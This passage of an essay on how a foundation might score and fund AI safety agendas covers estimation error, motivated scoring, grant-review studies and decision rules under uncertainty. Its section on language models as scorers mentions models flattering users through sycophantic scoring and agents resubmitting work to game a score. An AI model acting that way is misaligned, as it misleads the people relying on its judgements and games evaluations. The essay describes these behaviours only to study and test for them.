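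Errors can have heavy tails too, which makes an extreme estimate less convincing. The same essay gives the example of an invention with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100 units and roughly equal chances of being worth 1 unit or nothing. An analysis of the invention is right half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. If it gives 100, that value becomes about four times as likely as before, but its probability is still only 0.04%. It adds 0.04 units to the expected value, compared with 0.5 from the 1-unit outcome. A scorer who allows for extraordinary successes should therefore also consider how often such analyses go completely wrong.

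Karnofsky has said that he agrees with the essay's title. A large possible benefit doesn't disqualify a project in his view, but it can't replace evidence that the project will make a difference.

#### A standing penalty on new ideas

New agendas usually have the least certain scores, so the correction pulls their scores furthest towards the average. If funders then reject these agendas, nobody gathers the evidence that would make the scores more certain, and the correction could stay this large indefinitely.

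The formula is symmetrical, so it raises low scores as well as lowering high ones. If theory had scored 1 unit, the correction would have raised it to 1.8. The correction still lowers the score of a promising new agenda, but the people working on it can reduce the penalty by obtaining more evidence. Two independent estimates of 3.2 would halve theory's error variance and raise its corrected score to 2.40, level with interpretability, and four would raise it to 2.60. Karnofsky likewise gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. Four advisers who rely on the same argument would add much less than four independent estimates.

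A funder can also pay for the missing evidence. Monitoring and theory both have corrected scores of 2.24, but theory's true value is much less certain, so theory is more likely to turn out much better than interpretability. Learning theory's true value before making the grant would therefore be worth about 0.28 units, compared with 0.11 for monitoring. Small, early grants to speculative agendas can be worthwhile even when a large grant is not, provided they produce evidence that could change the decision about the large grant.

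### Choosing a prior for safety agendas

The prior mean should come from all the agendas the foundation considered, including those it rejected early. The finalists' average is too high because the foundation had already selected them for their high scores. Suppose the foundation began with 20 agendas that averaged 1.2 units. Monitoring would rank first with that prior mean, but theory would rank first if the foundation used the three finalists' average of about 2.8.

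To set the prior's width, the foundation needs to separate real differences from errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the scores is roughly the variance of the true values plus the average error variance. If the scores of 40 proposals have a variance of 5 and an average error variance of 4, the prior variance is about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the prior from the options themselves, using a more careful version of this reasoning. Smith and Winkler used one, as did a 2007 paper on decision trees whose co-author recalls it in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

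Three agendas are too few for this method. The foundation's scores have a variance of about 0.2, while independent errors of the stated sizes would produce a variance of about 1.75 on average, even if the agendas were equally good. The scores therefore provide no evidence of real differences between the agendas. The foundation has to take its prior from a larger pool.

Error sizes are harder to estimate. Disagreement between independent scorers gives a starting point, but it doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. The foundation could also ask scorers to assess old proposals whose results they don't know, then compare the scores with what the projects achieved. Its estimate of error size should leave out errors that raise every agenda's score equally, since including them would shrink the differences between agendas too much.

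Scorers may also have already applied a prior. An adviser who lowered theory's chance of success because most ambitious research fails has made part of the correction, and shrinking the score again would count that pessimism twice. The foundation should ask advisers what general expectations they built into their numbers, and adjust only where its own prior differs.

### When no prior is defensible

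The foundation can still try several priors that its advisers find plausible. If the same agenda ranks first under all of them, the advisers don't need to agree on a single prior. If the top agenda changes, as it does here when the prior mean moves from 1 to 3, the foundation should report the agendas as unranked and publish the priors at which the top agenda changes.

The foundation can also correct its expectations without a prior by using two panels. The first scores every agenda and picks a winner, and the second, which hasn't seen those scores, estimates the winner's value. Because the second panel's errors played no part in the choice, selection doesn't inflate its estimate unless both panels make the same mistakes. Cross-fitting, a statistical method based on this separation, was the best at reducing bias in Berman and colleagues' simulations when the treatments were similar. If the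 first panel gives theory 3.2 units and the second gives it 2.1, the foundation should plan for about 2.1. It still won't know whether theory was the right choice, since the second panel didn't score the other agendas.

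## Preventing and detecting motivated scoring

Motivated scoring is scoring that leans towards the result the scorer wants, whether or not the scorer knows it. A scorer who hopes monitoring will win may accept a favourable figure at once and look for mistakes only in an unfavourable one. A second panel is a fair check on the winning score only if its members don't share the first panel's preferences. If everyone on both panels builds monitoring software, both may overrate monitoring.

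Averaging scores reduces random error because independent errors partly cancel. If five scorers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. But if all five work on monitoring and each overrates it by half a unit, their average is half a unit too high, and adding more monitoring researchers with the same bias would not reduce that error. Correcting for the optimizer's curse would not remove it either, because that correction assumes that scores are right on average before the top-scoring agenda is selected.

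An honest minority view can look like a motivated score, so a foundation that discards every unusual score as biased will lose some of its most useful advice. An adviser who gives alignment theory 14 units in the long scenario, when everyone else gives it 8, may know an argument the others have missed. The foundation can ask what evidence would lower the score, and whether the adviser would accept the same kind of argument for a rival agenda. An honest dissenter can usually answer both questions.

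### What scorers stand to gain or lose

The most obvious stake is money. A monitoring researcher who scores monitoring highly may help fund her own laboratory. An employee of an AI company may favour monitoring because it would let the company sell more capable agents sooner. A theorist who has spent ten years on one approach would find it painful to conclude that the approach is worth little, even if no grant depended on the score.

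Past public claims can also bias scores. Someone who has predicted transformative AI by 2028 looks better if the foundation adopts the early forecast, under which monitoring ranks first. The foundation's staff may want to defend a grant they recommended last year. A researcher may also score a similar project too low because they see it as a competitor for the same money.

A score is more convincing when it goes against the scorer's interest, though having a stake in the result doesn't make a score wrong. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published evidence against its own work on sparse autoencoders, so its conclusion deserves more trust than the same conclusion from a rival team.

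### Eight small changes that reverse a ranking

In this invented example, each score is the product of success (S), adoption (A), risk reduction (R) and value (V). Under the balanced forecast, monitoring ranks last with 2.3 units, behind interpretability with 2.8 and theory with 3.2. The table shows how two of the cells change if a scorer raises each of monitoring's factors by 5% and cuts each of its rivals' factors by 5%.

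| Factor | Monitoring, short scenario | Alignment theory, long scenario |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.02 → 0.021 | 0.02 → 0.019 |
| A | 0.5 → 0.525 | 0.4 → 0.38 |
| R | 0.04 → 0.042 | 0.10 → 0.095 |
| V | 1 → 1.05 | 1 → 0.95 |
| Score in units | 4 → 4.9 | 8 → 6.5 |

Few readers would question any one of these changes. But four increases of 5% multiply a score by 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, and four cuts of 5% multiply it by 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the scorer makes these changes in every scenario, monitoring rises to 2.8 units, interpretability falls to 2.3 and theory falls to 2.6. This moves monitoring from last place to first, and changes of 4.2% would have been enough to do so.

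Random errors of the same size would almost never put monitoring ahead of theory. If each of the two agendas' eight factors is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, independently of the others, monitoring overtakes theory only when all eight errors favour it, a 1 in 256 chance. A motive matters so much because it pushes errors in the same direction, when they would otherwise mostly cancel.

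Fixing V at 1 for every agenda removes one way to bias the ranking, but the scorer can still put monitoring first by changing the other three factors by slightly more than 5.5%. The foundation can't prevent this by demanding more precise inputs, because nobody knows them to within 5%.

### Other routes into the estimate

A scorer can favour an agenda before scoring it. Defining the harm as any accident that kills more than 100 people favours monitoring, since deployed agents might cause many such accidents. Limiting the harm to a permanent loss of human control may favour theory. Requiring results within five years would exclude most theory. People can defend each of these choices in good faith, so a biased choice is hard to spot.

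The boundaries between scenarios offer a less visible route. Suppose 10 percentage points of the balanced forecast fall between 2040 and 2044. If a scorer starts the long scenario in 2045 instead of 2040, the probabilities change from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Interpretability then leads theory by 2.9 units to 2.6, though nobody's forecast has changed. The error lies in keeping the old scores. The medium scenario now includes years in which theory is worth 8 units, so theory's medium score should rise from 2 to:

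(0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 0.5 = 3.2

That score brings theory's total back to 3.2 units. Changing a boundary should never by itself change an agenda's total, so the foundation can easily test the scoring by comparing totals before and after the change.

Extra weights can have a similar effect. An advocate of monitoring might double the weight of the short scenario because few people are preparing for it. Monitoring would then lead with 3.5 units, ahead of theory at 3.2 and interpretability at 3.1. But the scores already reflect neglectedness, so the advocate would be counting it twice.

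A scorer can also lower a rival agenda's rank without changing its estimate, by calling the estimate unreliable. If the foundation corrects its scores for estimation error, an interpretability researcher could move theory below interpretability in the ranking just by describing theory's estimate as very uncertain.

The last route is to keep redoing the estimate and stop when it gives the preferred answer. Suppose a fresh set of defensible inputs has a 36% chance of putting monitoring ahead of theory. A scorer who rebuilds the estimate up to five times, stops when monitoring leads, and publishes only the last version will report that result 89% of the time (1 − 0.64⁵), even if every version is reasonable.

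#### How far free choices can move a result

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines an experiment that measured how much results vary when researchers can choose their methods. In the experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams first stated their views on immigration policy. The teams then all used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they estimated 1,253 models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

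Borjas and Breznau also reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects, but that finding is now in doubt. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) traced it to a coding error that effectively left out 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted it. After correction, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that researchers' free choices can produce almost any answer, but weak evidence that their politics drove those choices. Similarly, a wide spread of scores for an agenda is not enough to show that the scoring was motivated.

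### Evidence from grant review

#### Reviewers who favour their own area

The economist Danielle Li looked for bias in grant decisions by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), she linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

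Good applicants get more citations, so simply comparing applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't would have confused bias with quality. Committees have permanent and temporary members with similar qualifications but different influence, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality.

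Li measured each application's quality by counting citations to papers that closely matched it and came out too soon for the grant to have affected them. This worked for rejected applications too, because many researchers applied with nearly finished work. Related reviewers were better at telling good applications from bad ones. If the committees had treated related applicants like any others, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

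#### Reviewers who mark it down

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite tendency in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, which is large compared with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws in work they know well, and they found that the pattern did not fit evaluators acting out of private interest. Highly novel proposals also scored lower, though the researchers could not rule out that such proposals are worse on average.

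The two results may be compatible. NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and could help their own field, while the medical school's evaluators saw anonymous ideas at an early stage. The foundation therefore can't correct for expertise by deducting a fixed amount from every insider's score, since monitoring experts may overrate monitoring out of self-interest or underrate it because they know its problems better.

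#### How much reviewers disagree

Motivated scoring is hard to detect when even disinterested people disagree. In Pier, Brauer and colleagues' *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), 43 reviewers judged the same 25 applications in a replica of the NIH review process. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality, and an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research.

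All 25 applications had already won funding, however, so they were strong. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that agreement often appears to be zero within such a narrow group. Across the full range of applications to two funders, they found reliability above 0.6, where 1 would mean that differences between applications explain all the variation in scores. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. The foundation's three agendas are finalists, so it should expect its advisers to disagree about them even if nobody has a motive to skew the scores.

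A much larger study shows why checking for harsh or generous scorers won't solve the problem. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 of the 134,991 reviews they collected from four Norwegian funders. On a 7-point scale, a review differed from the average for its application by 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in this disagreement. Removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others.

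A monitoring researcher who overrates only monitoring proposals would not stand out as generous overall. Her bias would appear only in her scores for those proposals, where it would look like ordinary disagreement. To find it, the foundation has to compare each reviewer's scores with her stake in the agendas she is scoring.

#### Applying this to AI safety

These studies come from other fields, so their numbers don't apply directly to AI safety. The field is smaller than biomedicine, and an agenda's survival can depend on a single grant, which could make both expertise and bias stronger. The 2025 survey of AI safety researchers could not show whether experts favoured their own areas.

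A funder could collect this evidence by recording each scorer's agenda and comparing insiders' scores with outsiders'. Suppose monitoring researchers value monitoring at 3.0 units and everyone else values it at 2.3. The 0.7-unit gap might come from bias, from better knowledge, or from people joining agendas they already believe in. Later results can help separate these explanations. Better-informed insiders should be better at predicting which projects succeed, as Li's reviewers were, while biased insiders will expect too many monitoring projects to succeed.

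### Language models as scorers

A language model can score hundreds of proposals in an afternoon, but its scores can be biased even though it has no career to protect. Sycophancy, one of the problems that Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce, could lead a model to score monitoring higher for a user who seems to favour it. A model might also give higher scores to proposals in its own style, which would reward applicants who had used the same model to write them. If the company that trained the model has its own safety agenda, the model may have learned a flattering account of it.

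AI systems can also keep trying until they get a favorable result. Some of Chen's agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. An agent told to produce "a convincing ranking" might similarly redo an expected-value estimate until it gets the result it wants.

The foundation can test a model before relying on it:

1. Ask for scores without any hint about the desired result.
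2. Repeat the request with a note that the user has worked on monitoring for ten years, and then with the same note about theory.
3. Rewrite all the proposals in one style, change their order and repeat the request.
4. Compare the results with those of models from other companies.

If the model scores monitoring at 2.7 units when the user appears to favour it and 2.1 when the user appears to favour theory, the gap of 0.6 units is larger than theory's lead over interpretability. The scores would then be of little use for choosing between the agendas. Averaging 100 runs would reduce random variation but would not remove a bias shared by all the runs.

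A model that passes these tests scores consistently, but its scores could still be wrong. Having it score old proposals with known results would test its accuracy, but only if those results were published after its training cutoff. Otherwise, its training data may show which projects succeeded.

Models may be more useful as critics. AI reviewers did fairly well in that role in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. A foundation could ask a model for the strongest objections to each agenda, give every agenda the same number of attempts, and let people decide whether the objections should change a score.

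### Safeguards and their costs

#### Fix the rules first

The foundation can publish its final scoring sheet, scenario boundaries, and probabilities before anyone scores an agenda. This blocks several of the routes to motivated scoring described above and makes unwelcome results harder to hide. For example, Hesselberg and colleagues registered 15 predictions before their analysis. The data supported four, significantly contradicted four, and showed no significant result for the other seven.

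The drawback of setting rules early is that they can contain mistakes. Hesselberg and colleagues later found an error in their registered code, corrected it and listed the change. A foundation can do the same by dating every amendment and reporting the ranking under both the old and new rules.

#### Score one factor at a time

Each scorer can estimate adoption for all three agendas before estimating the reduction in risk. A scorer who generally favors monitoring is then less likely to score it too high on all four factors, and has to apply one standard of adoption to every agenda. However, some factors depend on each other, so scorers may have to estimate easy and hard cases separately, which doubles the number of estimates.

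#### Hide the totals

The foundation should hide the totals and other people's scores until everyone has submitted, because a scorer who doesn't know the current ranking can't tell how large a change would reverse it. The drawback is that scorers can't notice an absurd total, such as one implying that a small grant would remove half of all AI risk. They can check for this afterwards, provided they give a written reason for each revision and the foundation keeps the original score.

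The record of revisions can help reveal motivated scoring. If each correction were equally likely to help or hurt an agenda, the chance that eight independent corrections would all help it would be 1 in 256. Corrections are often not independent, since one new experiment can justify several, so the foundation should group those that share a reason.

#### Score before discussion

Panels can reach agreement without getting closer to the truth. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels reached 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A foundation that sees only one panel's final score could mistake a persuasive member's opinion for a reliable consensus. Collecting private scores before the discussion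 takes little effort, and the discussion can still bring out facts that some scorers missed.

#### Declare stakes

A useful declaration covers grants, employers, shares in companies, close colleagues among the applicants and past public predictions. It lets the foundation compare insiders' scores with outsiders', but it doesn't show how much a stake has changed a score. In a small field, almost everyone competent may have something to declare. If the foundation marks down everyone who declares something, it will reward people who leave things out.

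#### Set an opponent's score beside the advocate's

Suppose a theorist puts the chance that AI companies adopt the theory at 40%, and a critic puts it at 20%. The theory agenda no longer ranks first if that chance is below about 33%, so the foundation knows which factor to investigate. It should not average the two scores. An advocate who expects averaging can raise a score from 8 units to 12 and increase the average by 2, which gives the critic a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. The theorist and critic can identify where they disagree, and people with less at stake can estimate the disputed probability. Recruiting a competent critic for every agenda will take time that a small funder may not have.

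#### Hide or swap labels

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) tested the effect of hiding authors' names at an academic conference. Each of 657 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' identities and two who couldn't. Hiding identities significantly narrowed the gaps in scores and acceptance between students and other authors, and between authors from higher- and lower-ranked institutions.

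Names are easier to hide than agendas, because any expert can recognise a proposal for alignment theory. The foundation can instead test whether a study's result biases scorers. It could write two versions of a pilot study with identical methods, one with a result favourable to monitoring and one unfavourable, and give each to half of the scorers. If monitoring researchers rate the method 4 out of 5 when the result is favourable and 2.5 when it isn't, the result has affected their judgement of the method. This test requires more scorers. Because it also uses invented materials, the foundation should announce beforehand that it runs such tests and should keep the answers out of funding decisions.

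#### Check dated predictions

Scorers can turn parts of their estimates into predictions, such as whether two AI companies will install a monitoring tool by the end of 2027. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), penalises exaggeration. Suppose an advocate believes the chance is 60%. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives:

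0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

A series of predictions can reveal motive, though a single prediction is weak evidence of it. For example, an advocate might give a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events that would help monitoring, and only ten happen. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of ten or fewer happening would be about 5%. The case for motive is stronger if the same person's forecasts about interpretability and theory were accurate.

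This safeguard is slow and works best for near-term claims. Researchers may never be able to test how much a finished theory reduces the risk of catastrophe. A funder who rewards only a good forecasting record could therefore trust monitoring researchers more than theorists merely because predictions about monitoring can be checked sooner.

### The case against excluding interested experts

A fair objection to the simple rule of banning everyone with a stake is that it discards the best knowledge. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's finding that excluding closely linked reviewers would reduce bias towards certain subfields but lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) provides related evidence from Italy's academic promotion system, which assigns evaluators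 at random. Committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations.

Li's draft includes a model of how biased advice can still be useful. In a version with invented numbers, the values of monitoring proposals are spread evenly between 0 and 4 units, and the foundation's alternative is worth 3. Without advice, the foundation would reject every monitoring proposal, because they average only 2. An expert who can see each proposal's value, and privately gains the equivalent of half a unit when one is chosen, will recommend everything above 2.5. Those proposals average 3.25 units, so the foundation should follow the advice, which provides three quarters of the benefit it would get from an unbiased expert. If the private gain exceeds 1 unit, however, the recommended proposals average less than 3, so the foundation should ignore the expert.

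The foundation should therefore decide how much to rely on interested experts by the size of their stakes. The NIH evidence supports keeping reviewers who merely work in the same area. It doesn't cover an adviser whose salary depends on the grant, and it relies on citations as the measure of quality, which may favour established lines of research. Li also worries that bias towards familiar work can discourage people from entering a field.

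The foundation can use the expertise of researchers who have a stake in the result while limiting their influence on it. Monitoring researchers can estimate how likely a monitoring project is to succeed and explain their reasons. People with no stake can choose which harm to assess, the time horizon and the scenario probabilities, and make the final decision. An adviser who would receive the grant can answer questions but should not submit a score.

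## Allocating money and people when the ranking stays unstable

After correcting its scores for error and motive, the foundation may still find that alignment theory ranks first under the balanced forecast and monitoring ranks first under the early one. This would be a serious problem if the foundation had to give all $10 million to one agenda, but it can divide the money, and the best division often changes much less than the ranking does.

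### Dividing a budget under diminishing returns

Suppose the foundation is the only funder, no agenda's value depends on another's, and returns follow the logarithmic rule, under which each 1 percent increase in an agenda's money adds the same value. If the invented scores measure that value, the value of the last dollar an agenda receives is proportional to:

score / money the agenda receives

Moving a dollar from monitoring to theory does more good whenever this ratio is higher for theory. Once the ratios are equal, no move helps, so each agenda's share of the budget should match its share of the total score. Under the balanced forecast, monitoring contributes 2.3 of the total score of 8.3, so it gets 28% of the budget.

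| Forecast (short / medium / long) | Monitoring | Interpretability | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3) | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| Early (0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2) | 38% | 32% | 30% |

The order reverses completely, but no share changes by more than 11 percentage points. Choosing the wrong forecast also does little harm. If the foundation uses the balanced shares and the early forecast is right, it loses as much value as it would from a budget cut of about 3%. If value instead rose in direct proportion to spending and the foundation had given everything to theory, it would get 2.2 units rather than a possible 2.8, a loss of 21%.

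This stability disappears if projects have a minimum viable size. If no team can do useful work with less than $4 million, the foundation can support only two agendas. If it picks the two with the highest scores, theory's share falls from about half under the balanced forecast to nothing under the early one. The formula also fails when agendas depend on each other, as theory and interpretability may, because the foundation has to score combinations of agendas.

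A third exception affects most donors, because the shares describe how to divide all the money in a field. Suppose other funders already give monitoring $100 million a year, interpretability $200 million and theory $20 million, and the scores measure what another $10 million would add to each. With logarithmic returns, the foundation should give $7.8 million to theory and $2.2 million to interpretability under the balanced forecast. Under the early forecast, it should give $9.7 million to monitoring and the rest to theory. The ideal division of the whole field shifts by only 9 percentage points between the two forecasts, but that is about $29 million of the $330 million total, nearly three times the foundation's $10 million. A donor with $100,000 is too small to change the returns anywhere and should fund the agenda where the next dollar does the most good.

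### Rules that need no forecast

Some decision rules use the scores in each scenario without assigning the scenarios probabilities. Maximin chooses the agenda whose worst score is highest. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, chooses the agenda whose largest regret is smallest. An agenda's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best available score in that scenario. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) show how to calculate regret from a table one column at a time, where each column is a scenario.

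| Agenda | Scores (short / medium / long) | Worst score | Regrets (short / medium / long) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 / 2 / 1 | 1 | 0 / 2 / 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 1 / 4 / 3 | 1 | 3 / 0 / 5 | 5 |
| Alignment theory | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 |

Minimax regret picks theory, as does expected value under the balanced forecast. Maximin rejects theory and leaves monitoring and interpretability tied.

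*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Abraham Wald adapted maximin from game theory by treating nature as a player who works against the decision maker. That assumption makes sense against a human opponent, but the arrival date of AI doesn't respond to the foundation's choice of grant. Maximin also considers only each option's worst case. Theory would still lose if its long-scenario score were 8,000, because it scores 0 in the short scenario and the others score 1.

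Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes emergency shutdown procedures that are worth 7 units in the short scenario and nothing in the other two. Theory's regret in the short scenario rises from 4 to 7, while interpretability's largest regret rises only to 6, so the rule now picks interpretability. It rejects the shutdown proposal, which has the largest regret of all, at 8. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy, and many people would accept as an axiom that a rejected option should make no difference. The TU Delft slides recommend minimax regret for elected decision makers who may have to justify their choices afterwards, but that reason is more about accountability than about doing the most good.

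Both rules give better results when the foundation can split its grant. If value rises in proportion to spending, 36% for monitoring and 64% for theory cuts the largest regret from 4 to about 2.5. To raise the worst score as far as possible, the foundation would give 4/7 to monitoring, 2/7 to interpretability and 1/7 to theory:

- Short: (4 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 7 ≈ 2.6 units
- Medium: (4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 7 ≈ 2.6 units
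- Long: (4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 8) / 7 ≈ 2.6 units

This split is worth 2.6 units in every scenario, and therefore under every forecast. That is about 0.6 units less than the best single agenda under the balanced forecast and 0.2 less under the early one. The foundation can consider whether it doubts the forecasts enough to accept that loss in exchange for protection against a wrong one.

### Robust satisficing

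*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes another rule, called robust satisficing, for cases in which trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive. The decision maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that reaches it in the widest range of circumstances.

In the invented example, the best choice depends on where the foundation sets the bar. If the bar is 1 unit, either monitoring or interpretability will do, since both reach it in all three scenarios. If the bar is 3, interpretability is the best choice, since it reaches 3 in two scenarios and the others reach it in only one. If the bar is 5, theory is the only agenda that reaches it in any scenario.

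Researchers who use robust decision making, the method of searching simulated futures for conditions in which a plan fails, often recommend a rule of this kind. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines two objections to it. One is that a measure of robustness may implicitly assign probabilities, although the rule is meant for people who have none. In the example, with a bar of 2, every agenda passes in two scenarios out of three. If the foundation divides the long scenario into the 2040s and everything later, and the scores stay the same in both, interpretability and theory pass in three scenarios out of four and monitoring in two. Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, so splitting the long scenario doubles its weight relative to the others. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer.

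The other objection is that a decision maker who values robustness could still look for the most robust option instead of settling for one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Here the scenarios are the voters, and an agenda gets one approval for each scenario in which it does well enough. One advantage for the foundation is that an enormous score in a single scenario can't outweigh all the others, though this is a drawback if the enormous score is real.

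Some users of robust decision making claim less for it. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the RAND researcher Robert Lempert and his colleagues, who wrote that it "does not determine the best strategy" and instead leaves decision makers with a few key trade-offs to consider. The method can also suggest new options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), gives a flood-defence example in which a first round of analysis is used to find wall designs that nobody had considered. The split worth 2.6 units in every scenario is also a new option, since none of the three original proposals offered it.

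### Choosing with several forecasts at once

The foundation may know too little to pick one forecast but enough to rule out many. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest recognising a level of uncertainty for this situation, between ordinary statistical uncertainty and cases where nobody can assign a probability. At this level, people hold imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of forecasts with no weights attached.

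One rule for imprecise probabilities permits any agenda that ranks first under at least one forecast in the set, so it can eliminate some agendas even when several remain. With the balanced, early and middle forecasts, all three agendas are permissible, because each ranks first under one of them. If new evidence ruled out the early forecast, monitoring would no longer be permissible, because interpretability ranks above it under the other two.

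Permissible agendas may not be equally good. If they were, adding 0.1 units to one would settle the choice. Here, adding 0.1 units to theory still leaves all three permissible, because the forecasts disagree by more than that. The foundation then has to decide on other grounds, such as which team it trusts most. It should also keep to its choice for a while, because a funder that switches every year could pay to start all three agendas and make little progress on any.

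A more cautious rule is to compare the agendas by their lowest expected value across the set. That value is 2.3 units for both monitoring and interpretability, and 2.2 for theory. The 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 split has a higher minimum than any of the three alone.

### Ord's objection to minimising regret

In an interview released in August 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord said that anticipated regret distorts people's choices about AI timelines. He imagined finishing a book manuscript after three and a half years, then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher was still printing it. He would feel terrible, but writing the book could still have been the right decision in expectation. He made the same point about Yoshua Bengio's search for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Ord said that no textbook on rationality tells people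 to minimise the chance of feeling like a "chump". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists 14 common mistakes, including choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that would have more impact.

Ord is addressing regret as a feeling, which differs from the regret in Savage's rule. Someone who dreads wasting years on a project that finishes too late will avoid theory. Savage's rule picks theory because it also counts the 7 units that choosing monitoring would forgo if AI came late. People may feel that loss less keenly, since none of their work was suddenly wasted.

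The deeper disagreement is over whether expected value is usable at all. Ord's argument depends on a probability, such as his 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Advocates of robust methods reply that the evidence in such cases is too poor to support a probability, so a calculation based on one provides little information. Ord agrees that the uncertainty is enormous, and told 80,000 Hours that "We don't know" is the best short summary of when AI will arrive.

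Often the choice doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off could be anything from 20% to 50%. A project with ten times the impact of the alternative would still have five to eight times its expected impact, so it is the better choice throughout that range and nobody has to defend an exact figure. A project with only 1.5 times the impact would have between 0.75 and 1.2 times the alternative's, so the ranking depends on the exact figure and the objection to false precision has force. Ord thinks tenfold differences are fairly common, which explains much of his confidence.

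His practical advice also resembles a robust plan. He compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs both an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. The experts' disagreement doesn't justify planning only for whichever date is most convenient.

### Not knowing whether a grant helps or harms

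Most of the comparisons above assume that a grant does at least some good, but some people who study AI risk are unsure of that. They describe themselves as clueless when there are equally strong arguments that a grant helps and that it harms, and further analysis doesn't settle which effect is larger. For example, publishing a useful safety idea might improve cooperation between people who worry about different dangers, or it might draw attention away from a worse danger. If reasonable estimates of monitoring's net value run from −3 to +4 units, another 0.1 units of benefit would hardly matter. Funders who share this concern sometimes support indirect work instead, such as training researchers, though its value depends on what those researchers later do.

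One reply is that some research helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any. Studying what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI system's memory may be an example. The remaining question is how much safety research is like this. Technical work probably qualifies more often than policy work, because policy work affects more people with conflicting aims. Researchers can also cut the harmful details from a publication and keep the useful ones.

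Another reply is that every action might have unforeseen bad effects, so a vague possibility of harm shouldn't cancel a specific benefit. On this view, long chains of speculation also deserve less weight because more of their steps can fail. This reply works well against unspecified worries, but less well against Wei Dai's argument that solving visible safety problems could bring deployment forward, since he describes a specific mechanism.

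A foundation can't rule out doing harm by refusing every grant, because keeping the money could also turn out to be good or bad. Combining grants can help more. Suppose that putting all the money into monitoring is worth +3 units if companies would have deployed their systems anyway and −2 if they would have waited. Putting it all into explaining hidden dangers to company leaders is worth −1 in the first case and +4 in the second. Either grant alone could do harm, but splitting the money equally gives +1 in both cases, whatever their probabilities. The combination could still be harmful in a third case that the foundation overlooked.

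### One person within a community's portfolio

A field can put 28% of its people into monitoring, but a researcher who splits her time in the same proportions may never become expert in anything. Ord proposes that the community cover every plausible timeline while each person specialises.

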